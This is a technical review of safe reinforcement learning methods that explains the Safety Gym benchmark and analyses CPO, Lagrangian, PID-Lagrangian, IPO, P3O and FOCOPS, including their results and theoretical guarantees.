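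Suppose the robot must get 2 units closer to reach the goal, and a hazard lies in between. By default, the program that builds the environments, *engine.py* on GitHub, gives a reward of 1 for each unit of progress towards the goal and 1 more on arrival. The total reward is 3 by any path, because a robot that moves away from the goal on a detour loses reward and regains it on the way back. But a detour takes more steps, which leaves fewer for later goals.

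If the robot drives straight through and spends 10 steps inside the hazard, the crossing adds 10 to the episode's cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode in all their experiments, so the robot could make two such crossings in an episode without exceeding it, but not three. A feasible policy may therefore be in unsafe contact for up to 2.5% of the time. Safety Gym defines the costs, but users choose the limit.

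### How the benchmark scores an algorithm

Three measurements describe a training run: the average return of the final policy, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. Return and cost are undiscounted totals.

Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps, so runs of different lengths can be compared. They chose it over the excess above the cost limit because every unsafe contact carries a risk, even when the agent is still within its limit. They doubted that standard algorithms could ever reach a very low cost rate, because an algorithm that learns only from its latest experience, without older data or a model of the world, must keep having accidents to learn about them.

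The benchmark ranks any feasible agent, meaning one that meets the cost limit, above any infeasible one, whatever their returns. A robot that stands still on a safe spot, with a return of 0 and a cost of 0, ranks above one with a return of 20 and a cost of 26. Between two feasible agents with equal training, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. If one agent has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, the rule doesn't rank them.

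Averaging over environments requires a common scale, because a good return in Push is much smaller than a good return in Goal. The benchmark therefore divides return and cost rate by the scores of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. For violations it uses

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d)

where J_C is the final policy's average undiscounted cost per episode. (A tiny positive number replaces the denominator if PPO is itself within the limit.) With a limit of 25, if PPO's cost is 65 and the agent's is 45, the agent is 20 over and PPO is 40 over, so the normalised violation is 0.5. An agent with a cost of 25 or less scores 0.

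A violation can't be negative, so a safe run can't cancel out an unsafe one. Suppose half of an algorithm's runs end at a cost of 20 and half at 30, with PPO at 65 again. The average cost is 25, exactly the limit, but the violations are 0 and 0.125, which average 0.0625. A small positive score may therefore reflect only scatter around the limit, and Ray and colleagues accept an average violation within noise of zero.

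### PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms: PPO, TRPO, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO and TRPO received no information about cost, so their results show whether reward and safety conflict in these environments.

A Lagrangian baseline is an ordinary algorithm with the price λ added. In each round it adjusts λ by the usual rule, using the measured average cost per episode, and then updates the policy to favour actions with a high value of

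reward advantage − λ × cost advantage.

PPO-Lagrangian limits the size of the update by clipping, while TRPO-Lagrangian limits it by bounding the KL divergence. TRPO-Lagrangian is therefore closely related to PDO, which CPO had generally outperformed in 2017.

Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, with 30,000 steps of experience per update. Doggo trained for 100 million, with 60,000 per update. Each algorithm had 54 runs, with three seeds in each of the 18 environments. The researchers tuned the settings by hand and cautioned that the scores might not be the best each algorithm could achieve.

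### The results

These are the averages over the 18 environments, on the scale where PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but its final policies far exceeded the limit. Under the benchmark's first rule, the high return therefore doesn't count, and CPO ranks last of the three constrained algorithms. The constraint did have some effect, since CPO's average violation was about half that of TRPO, the algorithm it modifies.

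The two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit in nearly all cases and had much lower cost rates. Of the two, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

The averages by robot are less flattering to the Lagrangian methods.

| Robot | CPO return | CPO violation | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation |
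|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods met the limit but got almost no reward. Ordinary PPO and TRPO could teach Doggo to walk and reach its targets, so the robot wasn't the problem. The constrained algorithms had to learn to walk and avoid objects at the same time, and none managed both. Ray and colleagues concluded that safe locomotion needed further research.

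Doggo also accounts for about 60% of CPO's total violation, although it appears in only a third of the environments. Over Point and Car alone, CPO's average violation would be 0.357 instead of 0.593, which is still far above the Lagrangian scores.

CPO was no safer at level 2 than at level 1, although its published violation score fell from 0.757 to 0.428. Level 2 has more unsafe elements, so PPO's cost is much higher there. Because violation is scored relative to PPO's cost, the same excess over the limit gives a lower score at level 2. For example, if PPO's cost is 65 at level 1 and 200 at level 2, CPO was 30 over the limit at level 1 and 75 over at level 2.

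### Why did CPO miss the limit?

Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks previously used to test CPO. They report no experiment that isolates these errors. Their explanation is also incomplete, because Lagrangian methods rely on approximations too and, according to the same paper, still enforced the limit.

The explanation may lie in how each kind of algorithm responds to a repeated error. Suppose CPO's prediction of the next policy's cost is always 10 too low. Starting at the limit of 25, CPO picks an update that should keep the cost at 25, but the cost rises to 35. In the next round, it measures 35, picks an update that should bring the cost back to 25, and gets 35 again. CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so it doesn't correct for past misses. A Lagrangian method in the same position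 would raise λ at every update until the excess was gone, because it adjusts λ using the measured cost and doesn't need an accurate forecast.

A steady error of this kind could explain the results with Point and Car. Doggo is harder to explain, because CPO's violations were slightly worse than PPO's. CPO was so far above the limit that it would often find no feasible update and switch to its recovery step, which ignores reward and is meant only to lower cost. If many recovery steps failed to lower the cost, either the estimated cost gradient was probably poor or the line search probably shortened the steps until they had little effect.

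Several differences between the 2017 and 2019 tests might also have contributed to CPO's violations. The most obvious is that Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping, which had given CPO a margin of safety. But Achiam and colleagues had found that the ant stayed nearly within the limit even without shaping, so the missing margin alone is unlikely to explain such large violations. The Lagrangian baselines had no shaping either.

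Discounting is a less obvious possible cause of the constraint violations. The Safety Gym limit applies to undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps, while policy updates usually rely on discounted advantages. Suppose a program measures the remaining allowance without discounting but predicts the effect of an update with a discount factor of 0.99, and doesn't convert between the two. At a cost of 15 under a limit of 25, it could accept an update that adds a collision every tenth step, because the predicted increase would be about 10. The actual increase would be 100, bringing the cost to 115. A Lagrangian method would be less exposed to this mistake because it uses the cost advantages for the direction of the update and measures the size of the excess directly.

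The 2017 tasks made such a mismatch less likely. In Point-Gather, where episodes lasted 15 steps and γ was 0.995, a cost at the very end still counted for about 93% of its undiscounted value, and CPO followed the limit almost exactly. But CPO also did reasonably well in Ant-Circle, where episodes lasted 500 steps and a cost at the end counted for only 8%. Only a controlled test could show whether discounting harmed CPO in 2019, because the answer depends on details of the program.

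Random layouts made the cost of an episode less predictable. In the Circle tasks the safe strip was always in the same place, but a Safety Gym robot might start in open space in one episode and among hazards in the next. Each update for Point and Car used 30 episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of their average would be about 5.5, more than a fifth of the limit. The 2017 updates used at least 200 episodes for the ant and more than 3,000 in Point-Gather.

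Noise is a weak explanation too. CPO kept approximately to the limit in Gather, which also placed new apples and bombs at the start of each episode, and in Humanoid-Circle, which used only about 50 episodes per update. Random errors should leave the cost too low about as often as too high. They would produce a small positive violation, like that of the Lagrangian methods, and the scatter would have to be very large to produce one of 0.593.

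The remaining possible explanation is tuning. In 2017, CPO took unsafe steps with the more complex robots until its inventors found a suitable setting for estimating cost advantages. A poor choice of this setting for Doggo might have had the same effect in 2019. However, CPO's lead inventor helped with the tuning and had good reason to want the algorithm to succeed. Tuning may also have distorted the earlier comparison, since Achiam and colleagues tried only two step sizes for PDO's Lagrange multiplier.

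OpenAI described the outcome as "overturning a previous result in the field". That is fair to say of the general claim that CPO controls cost better than Lagrangian methods, but the new study did not repeat the old experiments. Safety Gym includes a debugging task similar to Circle but leaves it out of the benchmark. Running both algorithms on that task, then adding random layouts, longer episodes and more objects one at a time, would have shown where CPO began to fail.

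### PID-Lagrangian and the swinging price

The 2019 results made Lagrangian methods the baseline to beat, but the cost and the Lagrange multiplier tend to oscillate during training, a known defect of these methods. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed overshoot or oscillation in a majority of Safety Gym environments and proposed a remedy from control engineering.

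The swings come from how λ accumulates. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The penalty is then too high, and the cost keeps falling. λ falls while the cost is below the limit and is lowest when the cost returns to it, so the cost overshoots again.

The example of the short and long routes shows this exactly. Let the agent adjust p, its probability of taking the short route, gradually, at a speed equal to the slope of the Lagrangian, 4 − 30λ. Let λ change at α times the excess cost, which is 30p − 15. Combining the two gives

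acceleration of p = −900α(p − ½).

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The agent oscillates around the best policy, p = ½, and never settles, as long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays above 0. In most learning problems, the curvature of the objective damps the oscillation somewhat, but here return and cost are both linear in p, so there is no curvature to damp it.

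Engineers call a control rule that responds to the accumulated error integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost since the last measurement. The initials give the method its name, PID. At each update it computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

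where the three constants K set the strength of each response. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method. In the two-route example, a proportional term of strength β adds friction:

acceleration of p = −900α(p − ½) − 900β × (speed of p).

The swings now die out, and p settles at ½.

The table below shows what each term does when the limit is 25 and the cost rises and falls as in the first column. The constants are K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.02, and the cost before the first row was 25.

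| Measured cost | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term | λ, with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the integral term alone, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising after the cost has started to fall. The proportional term makes the multiplier peak at the same time as the cost, then lowers it quickly once the cost is under the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier earlier, while the cost is rising. It has no effect when the cost falls, so it never discourages an improvement. The integral term is still necessary because only it can hold the multiplier above zero when the cost is exactly at the limit.

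Stooke and colleagues added these terms to a version of PPO and tested it mainly in the environments PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoButton1 and DoggoGoal2. In DoggoButton1, the cost swung repeatedly under the ordinary method at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and a proportional term damped the swings.

Raising the integral gain K_I can also remove the swings, but it reduces the return. With a high K_I in DoggoButton1, the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes, so many updates trained the agent only on cost or only on reward. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, the multiplier held fairly steady and the agent could learn from reward at every update. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced violations for every K_I below about 0.1, so K_I needs less careful tuning. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1. It also slowed the rise in cost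 while the agent was still under the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

The right Lagrange multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If both routes in the earlier example gave ten times as much reward, the balancing multiplier would be 1.33 instead of 0.133, and the same controller would take longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With this correction, learning in PointGoal1 was nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

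They described their results as a new state of the art on the Safety Gym benchmarks. Their evidence was narrower than the original benchmark, covering a handful of environments with four runs per setting. They set cost limits of 50 or more for the Car and Doggo tasks, where Ray and colleagues had used 25. They measured training safety by adding up only the cost above the limit, whereas the cost rate includes all cost. They compared their results with the ordinary Lagrangian method, not with CPO.

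A later test showed less benefit. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In its car navigation task, the average cost during training was 13.72 with PID-Lagrangian and 16.65 with TRPO-Lagrangian, and the returns were the same. However, averages are of limited use for this comparison, because a cost that swings evenly around a level has the same average as one that stays there.

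## How Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) works and its first tests, 2022

After the Safety Gym results, every established method of keeping an agent within a cost limit had a known weakness. CPO often failed to stay within the limit, and Lagrangian methods depended on the starting value and step size of a multiplier that tended to oscillate. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems with P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO's objective when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The penalty's weight, κ, can stay fixed throughout training.

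Other algorithms share the abbreviation P3O, including Policy-on Policy-off Policy Optimization (Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola, 2020), an unrelated method that alternates between learning from the current policy's data and from older data.

### Four objections to CPO

Zhang and colleagues find four faults in CPO. Its linear and quadratic approximations introduce errors, so the policies it learns only nearly satisfy the constraint. Its update formula contains the inverse of a very large matrix. With more than one constraint, the Lagrange multipliers have no simple formula, so CPO must run a separate optimisation inside every update. Finally, if a policy violates the constraint so badly that no nearby policy satisfies it, CPO has to use samples on recovery steps.

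The objection about the matrix is somewhat overstated, because CPO uses the conjugate gradient method and never computes the inverse directly. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) acknowledge this in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, but they attribute CPO's errors to sampled episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method itself. P3O avoids the last two sources of error by taking ordinary gradient steps, but it still has to learn from samples.

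### Exact penalties

P3O relies on a technique from optimisation theory called an exact penalty. Consider the problem of minimising −x subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, and the Lagrange multiplier is 1, because raising the limit by a small amount improves the objective by the same amount. Now replace the constraint with a penalty on the excess:

minimise −x + κ·max(0, x − 1).

Below x = 1 the penalty is zero, so increasing x helps. Above x = 1 the objective changes at a rate of κ − 1, and the result depends on whether κ is larger than the multiplier.

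| Penalty | κ | Values of x that minimise the objective |
|---|---|---|
| κ·max(0, x − 1) | 0.5 | none, because the objective keeps falling as x grows |
| κ·max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 1 and every value above it |
| κ·max(0, x − 1) | 2 | 1 |
| κ·max(0, x − 1)² | 2 | 1.25 |
| κ·max(0, x − 1)² | 20 | 1.025 |

The penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one when κ is 2, 3 or 300. With a squared penalty, the minimum is at 1 + 1/(2κ), which is always above the limit of 1. The squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small violation improves the objective by more than the penalty it adds.

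An exact penalty also solves the earlier problem of the short and long routes, where no fixed price per unit of cost made the half-and-half policy the only best choice. If p is again the probability of taking the short route, the penalised problem is

minimise −(6 + 4p) + κ·max(0, 30p − 15).

The objective falls as p rises to ½. Beyond that, it changes at a rate of 30κ − 4, which is positive for any κ above 0.133, so p = ½ is then the only minimum. An ordinary fixed penalty applies to every unit of cost, including the 25 that the limit allows. The exact penalty applies only to the excess, so the designer needs a large enough weight rather than one precise value.

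Other researchers have made squared penalties work by combining them with a Lagrange multiplier. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such a combination as equivalent to the constrained problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also combines the two, and scales the penalty by how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy.

### The logarithmic barrier in IPO

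Zhang and colleagues name Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) as the method most similar to P3O. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, also start from PPO's clipped objective, but they add a logarithmic term that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit from below. In the one-variable problem, IPO would

maximise x + log(1 − x)/t

where t is a setting that the user chooses. The solution is x = 1 − 1/t, so t = 20 gives 0.95 and t = 50 gives 0.98. This matches the theorem in the IPO paper, which bounds the loss from using the barrier by m/t for m constraints. The theorem applies only if the best policy is strictly inside the limit.

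The barrier keeps x below the limit, but it is undefined when x is above the limit, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. An agent that starts at x = 1.5 therefore can't use the IPO objective until some other procedure has brought x below the limit. P3O's penalty is defined and has a useful gradient on both sides of the limit.

Liu and colleagues tested IPO on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a two-legged running robot with a speed limit, using ten seeds. They reported higher returns and lower costs than CPO in all three tasks, although CPO learned faster. They also found that a larger t raised both reward and cost but slowed learning. Zhang and colleagues did not compare P3O with IPO, so the 2022 results don't show whether P3O improves on IPO, the method most similar to it.

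### The P3O loss

P3O uses the same prediction of cost as CPO, based on the states that the old policy visited, but expresses it per step. Let ρ again be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The average of ρA_C over the recorded steps is the predicted change in discounted cost, multiplied by 1 − γ. Multiplying CPO's cost condition by 1 − γ therefore gives

E[ρA_C] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ 0.

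The second term is an offset based on how far the current policy's discounted cost is from the limit. With γ = 0.99, a cost 10 under the limit gives an offset of −0.1, so the average of ρA_C can rise to 0.1 before the predicted cost reaches the limit.

P3O adds clipping and turns the condition into a penalty. The program minimises

L = L_R + κ·max(0, L_C)

L_R = −E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)]

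L_C = E[max(ρA_C, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_C)] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d).

L_R is PPO's objective with its sign reversed, because the program minimises a loss instead of maximising a gain. L_C takes the maximum of two estimates where L_R takes the minimum, because a lower cost is better. Both therefore use the more pessimistic estimate. The table shows the effect on cost with the usual ε of 0.2.

| Cost advantage A_C | Ratio ρ | ρA_C | With ρ clipped | Value used |
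|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 |

In the first row, the policy has halved the probability of a costly action, but the loss counts only the reduction to 0.8 of the old probability. In the second row, the policy has made the costly action more likely, and the loss counts the whole increase. For actions that lower the cost, the loss counts any decrease in probability in full but counts an increase only up to a limit.

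One round of training runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record its states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the reward and cost advantages, and the current policy's cost J_C(π_k).
3. Take repeated gradient steps on L, and stop early if the average KL divergence from the old policy leaves the permitted range.
4. Update the networks that predict future reward and future cost.

At the start of step 3, the two policies are identical and the average cost advantage is zero, so L_C equals the offset. If the current policy is over the limit, the penalty acts from the first gradient step. If it is under the limit, the algorithm behaves like PPO until the predicted cost reaches the limit. The weight on cost is therefore always either 0 or κ, whereas a Lagrangian method can settle on a value in between.

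Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this abrupt change. They argue that P3O penalises the agent only after it has broken the constraint, which makes learning unstable near the limit. Their successor algorithm, IP3O, uses a smooth curve that also rewards the agent for staying below the limit. Their description of P3O does not quite match the loss in the 2022 paper, where the penalty can start as soon as an update is predicted to cross the limit.

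It better fits a widely used version of the code, the one in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. This version leaves the cost term unclipped and sets the offset to the episode cost minus the limit, without the factor 1 − γ. A policy whose episode cost is 10 below the limit then has an offset of −10 instead of −0.1. The average of ρA_C will rarely reach 10, so in effect the penalty stays off until the measured cost exceeds the limit. Hazra and colleagues took their P3O baseline from this library. A score for "P3O" may therefore come from a different loss than the one Zhang and colleagues published.

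### Choosing κ

The penalty works only if κ exceeds the Lagrange multiplier, which is unknown beforehand and changes from update to update. The two-dimensional example used earlier for CPO shows how much this matters. The step (x₁, x₂) must stay within a disc of radius 1. Both coordinates raise the return, but only x₁ raises the cost. An idealized P3O would find the exact minimum of −(x₁ + x₂) + κ·max(0, c + x₁) in the disc, where c is the current cost minus the limit.

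| c | Step with κ = 1 | Step with κ = 2 | Step with κ = 20 | CPO's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | (0.1, 0.995), at the limit | (0.1, 0.995), at the limit | (0.1, 0.995), at the limit | (0.1, 0.995), at the limit |
| 0.8 | (0, 1), 0.8 over | (−0.707, 0.707), 0.09 over | (−0.8, 0.6), at the limit | (−0.8, 0.6), at the limit |
| 1.2 | (0, 1), 1.2 over | (−0.707, 0.707), 0.49 over | (−0.999, 0.053), 0.20 over | (−1, 0), 0.20 over |

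The multiplier is 0.90 in the first row and 2.33 in the second. A κ of 1 is enough for a policy just under the limit, but it does not lower the cost of a policy that is already 0.8 over. P3O uses the same formula in all three cases, and with κ = 20 its steps almost match CPO's, even in the last row, where no feasible step exists and CPO has to switch to its recovery rule.

A very large κ has drawbacks too. When the policy is over the cost limit, the cost gradient overwhelms the reward gradient, and κ multiplies any error in the cost estimate. Zhang and colleagues give two ways to choose κ, one of which is to multiply it by a constant slightly above 1 after each gradient step, up to a maximum. If κ starts at 1 and grows by 10% a step, it passes 20 after 32 steps.

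The other approach is to fix κ and normalise the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Advantages then have roughly the same scale in every task, so one κ can suit many tasks. The paper's experimental settings include a κ of 20. Zhang and colleagues report that both approaches work and that learning is stable over a wide range of κ.

Normalising the cost advantages can shift the point at which the penalty starts, because the published formula doesn't rescale the offset. Suppose the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 5 and the offset is −0.1. The average of ρA_C can then rise to 0.5 in its original units before the penalty starts, so the update may add 50 to the predicted discounted cost when only 10 remains before the limit. Dividing the offset by the same standard deviation avoids this.

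Belouadah and colleagues argue that penalty methods, which they count P3O among, need carefully chosen and often large penalty factors. They say a poor choice leads to either excessive caution or lasting constraint violations.

### Does a large enough κ guarantee the right solution?

The paper's main theorem concerns the version of the problem without clipping, in which the states come from the new policy. Zhang and colleagues claim that if κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions.

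The one-variable example contradicts this when κ equals the multiplier. Both are then 1, which meets the condition, but every x above 1 solves the penalised problem along with the correct solution. The error is in the second half of the proof, which supposes that an infeasible policy minimises the penalised objective. The proof shows that the constrained solution does at least as well and treats this as a contradiction, but the two could tie. If κ is strictly greater than the largest multiplier, the infeasible policy does strictly worse and the argument works. The correction makes little practical difference, since a user can choose a slightly larger κ.

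A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the constrained solution also minimises the Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues derive this from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum. These conditions guarantee only that the Lagrangian is level at the solution, so that point could be a minimum, a maximum or neither. It has to be a minimum if the problem is convex, meaning that the objective and the constraint curve only upwards, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex.

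A simple example of failure is minimising −x² for x between 0 and 3, subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, and the multiplier is 2. The Lagrangian, −x² + 2(x − 1), has zero slope at x = 1, but that point is its maximum. With κ = 3, which exceeds the multiplier, the penalised objective is −1 at x = 1 and −3 at x = 3, so its minimum is at x = 3, far over the limit. The penalised problem gives the correct answer only when κ is above 4.

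Small steps reduce this danger. With κ = 3, the theorem's guarantee of a global solution fails, but the correct answer, x = 1, is still a local minimum of the penalised objective. An algorithm that starts nearby and moves gradually will therefore stay there.

The assumption holds if a problem has finitely many states and actions and the agent can use any policy, because the constrained problem can then be written as a linear program, which has the required property. But a neural network can represent only some of these policies, and its return and cost are nonlinear functions of its parameters. Hazra and colleagues' version of the theorem also requires Slater's condition, which is that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. This condition ensures that a suitable multiplier exists in convex problems, but it doesn't make a neural network's problem convex.

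### What remains of the guarantees in practice

The loss that the program minimises differs from the problem in the theorem. It uses states from the old policy, clipped ratios, and advantages estimated from sampled episodes. The program also takes a limited number of gradient steps instead of finding the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues analyse only the change of states. They show that it alters the penalised objective by at most

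(1 + κm) · γε√(2δ) / (1 − γ)

where m is the number of costs, δ is the average KL divergence between the policies, and ε is here the largest average advantage in any state, for reward or cost. The bound grows with κ, so it supports their advice to keep κ finite and the updates small.

The bound is too loose to be a useful numerical guarantee. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99, κ = 20 and a KL divergence of up to 0.01, the bound for one cost is about 294ε. The average advantage always lies between −ε and ε, whichever policy's states are used, so changing the states can alter the reward term by at most 2ε and the penalty by at most 40ε, or 42ε in total. The bound is tighter than this only when the KL divergence is below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the permitted maximum.

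No theorem in the paper covers the clipped loss, the sampling error or the result of the gradient steps. The paper states that solving the original update exactly would always improve the return and satisfy the constraint. As with CPO, the claim about return holds only if the starting policy is feasible. In practice, P3O has no useful guarantee of staying within the limit during training. The exact-penalty argument explains why a sufficiently large fixed weight can work, but whether it does has to be tested in experiments.

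### FOCOPS, the other first-order baseline

The 2022 tests compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), which Zhang, Vuong and Ross introduced in 2020. FOCOPS first works out the best update as if the agent could choose any policy, without the restrictions of a neural network. In each state, this ideal policy is proportional to

π_k(a|s) · exp((A − λA_C)/τ)

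where λ is the price of cost and τ, called the temperature, controls how far the policy moves. The program then trains the network to imitate the ideal policy as closely as possible, leaving out states where the network has already moved too far from the old policy.

Suppose an agent turns left or right with equal probability. Turning left has reward and cost advantages of 1, and turning right has −1 for both. With τ = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, the ideal probability of turning left is about 0.66. At λ = 1 it stays at 0.5, and at λ = 2 it falls to about 0.21.

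In theory, a further optimisation determines both λ and τ, but Zhang, Vuong and Ross found this impractical for large problems. Their FOCOPS program instead fixes τ and, like a Lagrangian method, raises or lowers λ according to the measured cost. The P3O paper describes these extra settings as a disadvantage compared with P3O's single κ.

### The AntCircle and PointGather results

Zhang and colleagues based their programs on the code that Ray and colleagues had released with Safety Gym. They adapted two tasks from the 2017 CPO experiments. In AntCircle, episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 50, so the ant could spend 5% of its time outside the safe area, compared with 2% under the 2017 limit. PointGather had eight apples and eight bombs, episodes of 100 steps and a limit of 0.5 bombs per episode. Although each bomb also took 1 point off the reward, ordinary PPO still exceeded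 the limit.

Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. The table gives the average results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | AntCircle return | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather return | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
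| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.08 ± 19.87 | 34.50 ± 11.21 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O had the highest average return in both tasks. In AntCircle, its average cost was under the limit but closer to it than that of PPO-Lagrangian or FOCOPS, so part of its advantage may come from using more of the permitted cost. Its lead over FOCOPS there could also be due to chance, since their intervals overlap. PointGather is stronger evidence for P3O because P3O's cost there was about the same as that of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, so greater risk can't explain its higher return.

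The paper's claim that P3O "satisfies the hard constraint" is too strong for PointGather, where P3O's average cost was 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. PPO-Lagrangian was the only algorithm with an average below the limit, so it would rank first on this task under the Safety Gym ranking rule. However, the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, and an average below the limit doesn't mean that every run met the constraint.

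CPO clearly exceeded the limit in PointGather. Its average in AntCircle was also above the limit, but its interval of about 48 to 67 includes the limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CPO's approximations caused the violations, but they did not test this. The setting for estimating advantages may also have contributed in AntCircle. Zhang and colleagues used 0.97 for every algorithm, while CPO's inventors had chosen 0.5 for the cost advantages of the more complex robots.

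Five of the six percentage gains stated in the paper differ from the usual calculation, which divides the improvement by the baseline's score. Dividing by P3O's own score instead gives figures within about two percentage points of all six.

| Comparison | Stated gain | Divided by the baseline's score | Divided by P3O's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle, over CPO | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| AntCircle, over PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 34% | 25% |
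| AntCircle, over FOCOPS | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| PointGather, over CPO | 34% | 47% | 32% |
| PointGather, over PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 31% | 24% |
| PointGather, over FOCOPS | 31% | 46% | 31% |

The unusual calculation makes P3O's advantage look smaller than it was. Four of the stated gains still differ from the calculation's results, three by one percentage point and one by two, possibly because of rounding, slightly different data or arithmetic errors.

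Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit in AntCircle. P3O's cost settled close to each limit, while the baselines were more conservative and overshot more while reducing violations.

### PointGoal, two constraints and several agents

The only standard Safety Gym task in the paper is PointGoal, with the usual limit of 25. Zhang and colleagues plotted the results for P3O, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian but gave no final scores. CPO again exceeded the limit and earned a high return, which they call "meaningless", while they say P3O can improve its return and still meet the constraint. The CPO result agrees with the 2019 finding, but the test covers only one of the 18 Safety Gym environments with a safety cost. It includes none of the environments with Doggo, on which every constrained algorithm had failed in 2019.

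A modified Safety Gym task tested P3O with two separate costs. The robot had to reach a target while keeping its hazard cost to 25 and its pillar cost to 20 per episode. P3O adds one penalty for each cost:

κ·max(0, L_hazard) + κ·max(0, L_pillar).

Taking the positive part of each term separately prevents a robot that is well under one limit from using the spare allowance to break the other.

When the loss included only one of the costs, P3O controlled that cost but exceeded the other limit. With both included, it met both limits by the end of training, but its return was lower. Early in training, the robot often entered hazards, which lay near its starting point, but it moved too randomly to reach the pillars. As it learned to drive faster, the pillars became the harder constraint. P3O could therefore recover from a violation at the start and respond to a danger that appeared later.

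The multi-agent test used three simulated agents and three destinations. The agents shared a reward for approaching the destinations and a cost of 1 whenever any two collided, with a cost limit of 0.5 per 25-step episode. In one version, each agent learned only from its own observations. In the other, the networks that predicted future reward and cost received all three agents' observations during training. Both versions improved the reward while controlling collisions, but the version with shared observations achieved a higher reward and kept to the cost limit more strictly.

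The two-constraint and multi-agent tests compared P3O only with variants of itself and with unconstrained PPO. They show that P3O's loss extends easily to these settings, but not that P3O would do better than a Lagrangian method, which can also use a separate multiplier for each cost.

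## Later benchmark suites, 2021 to 2025

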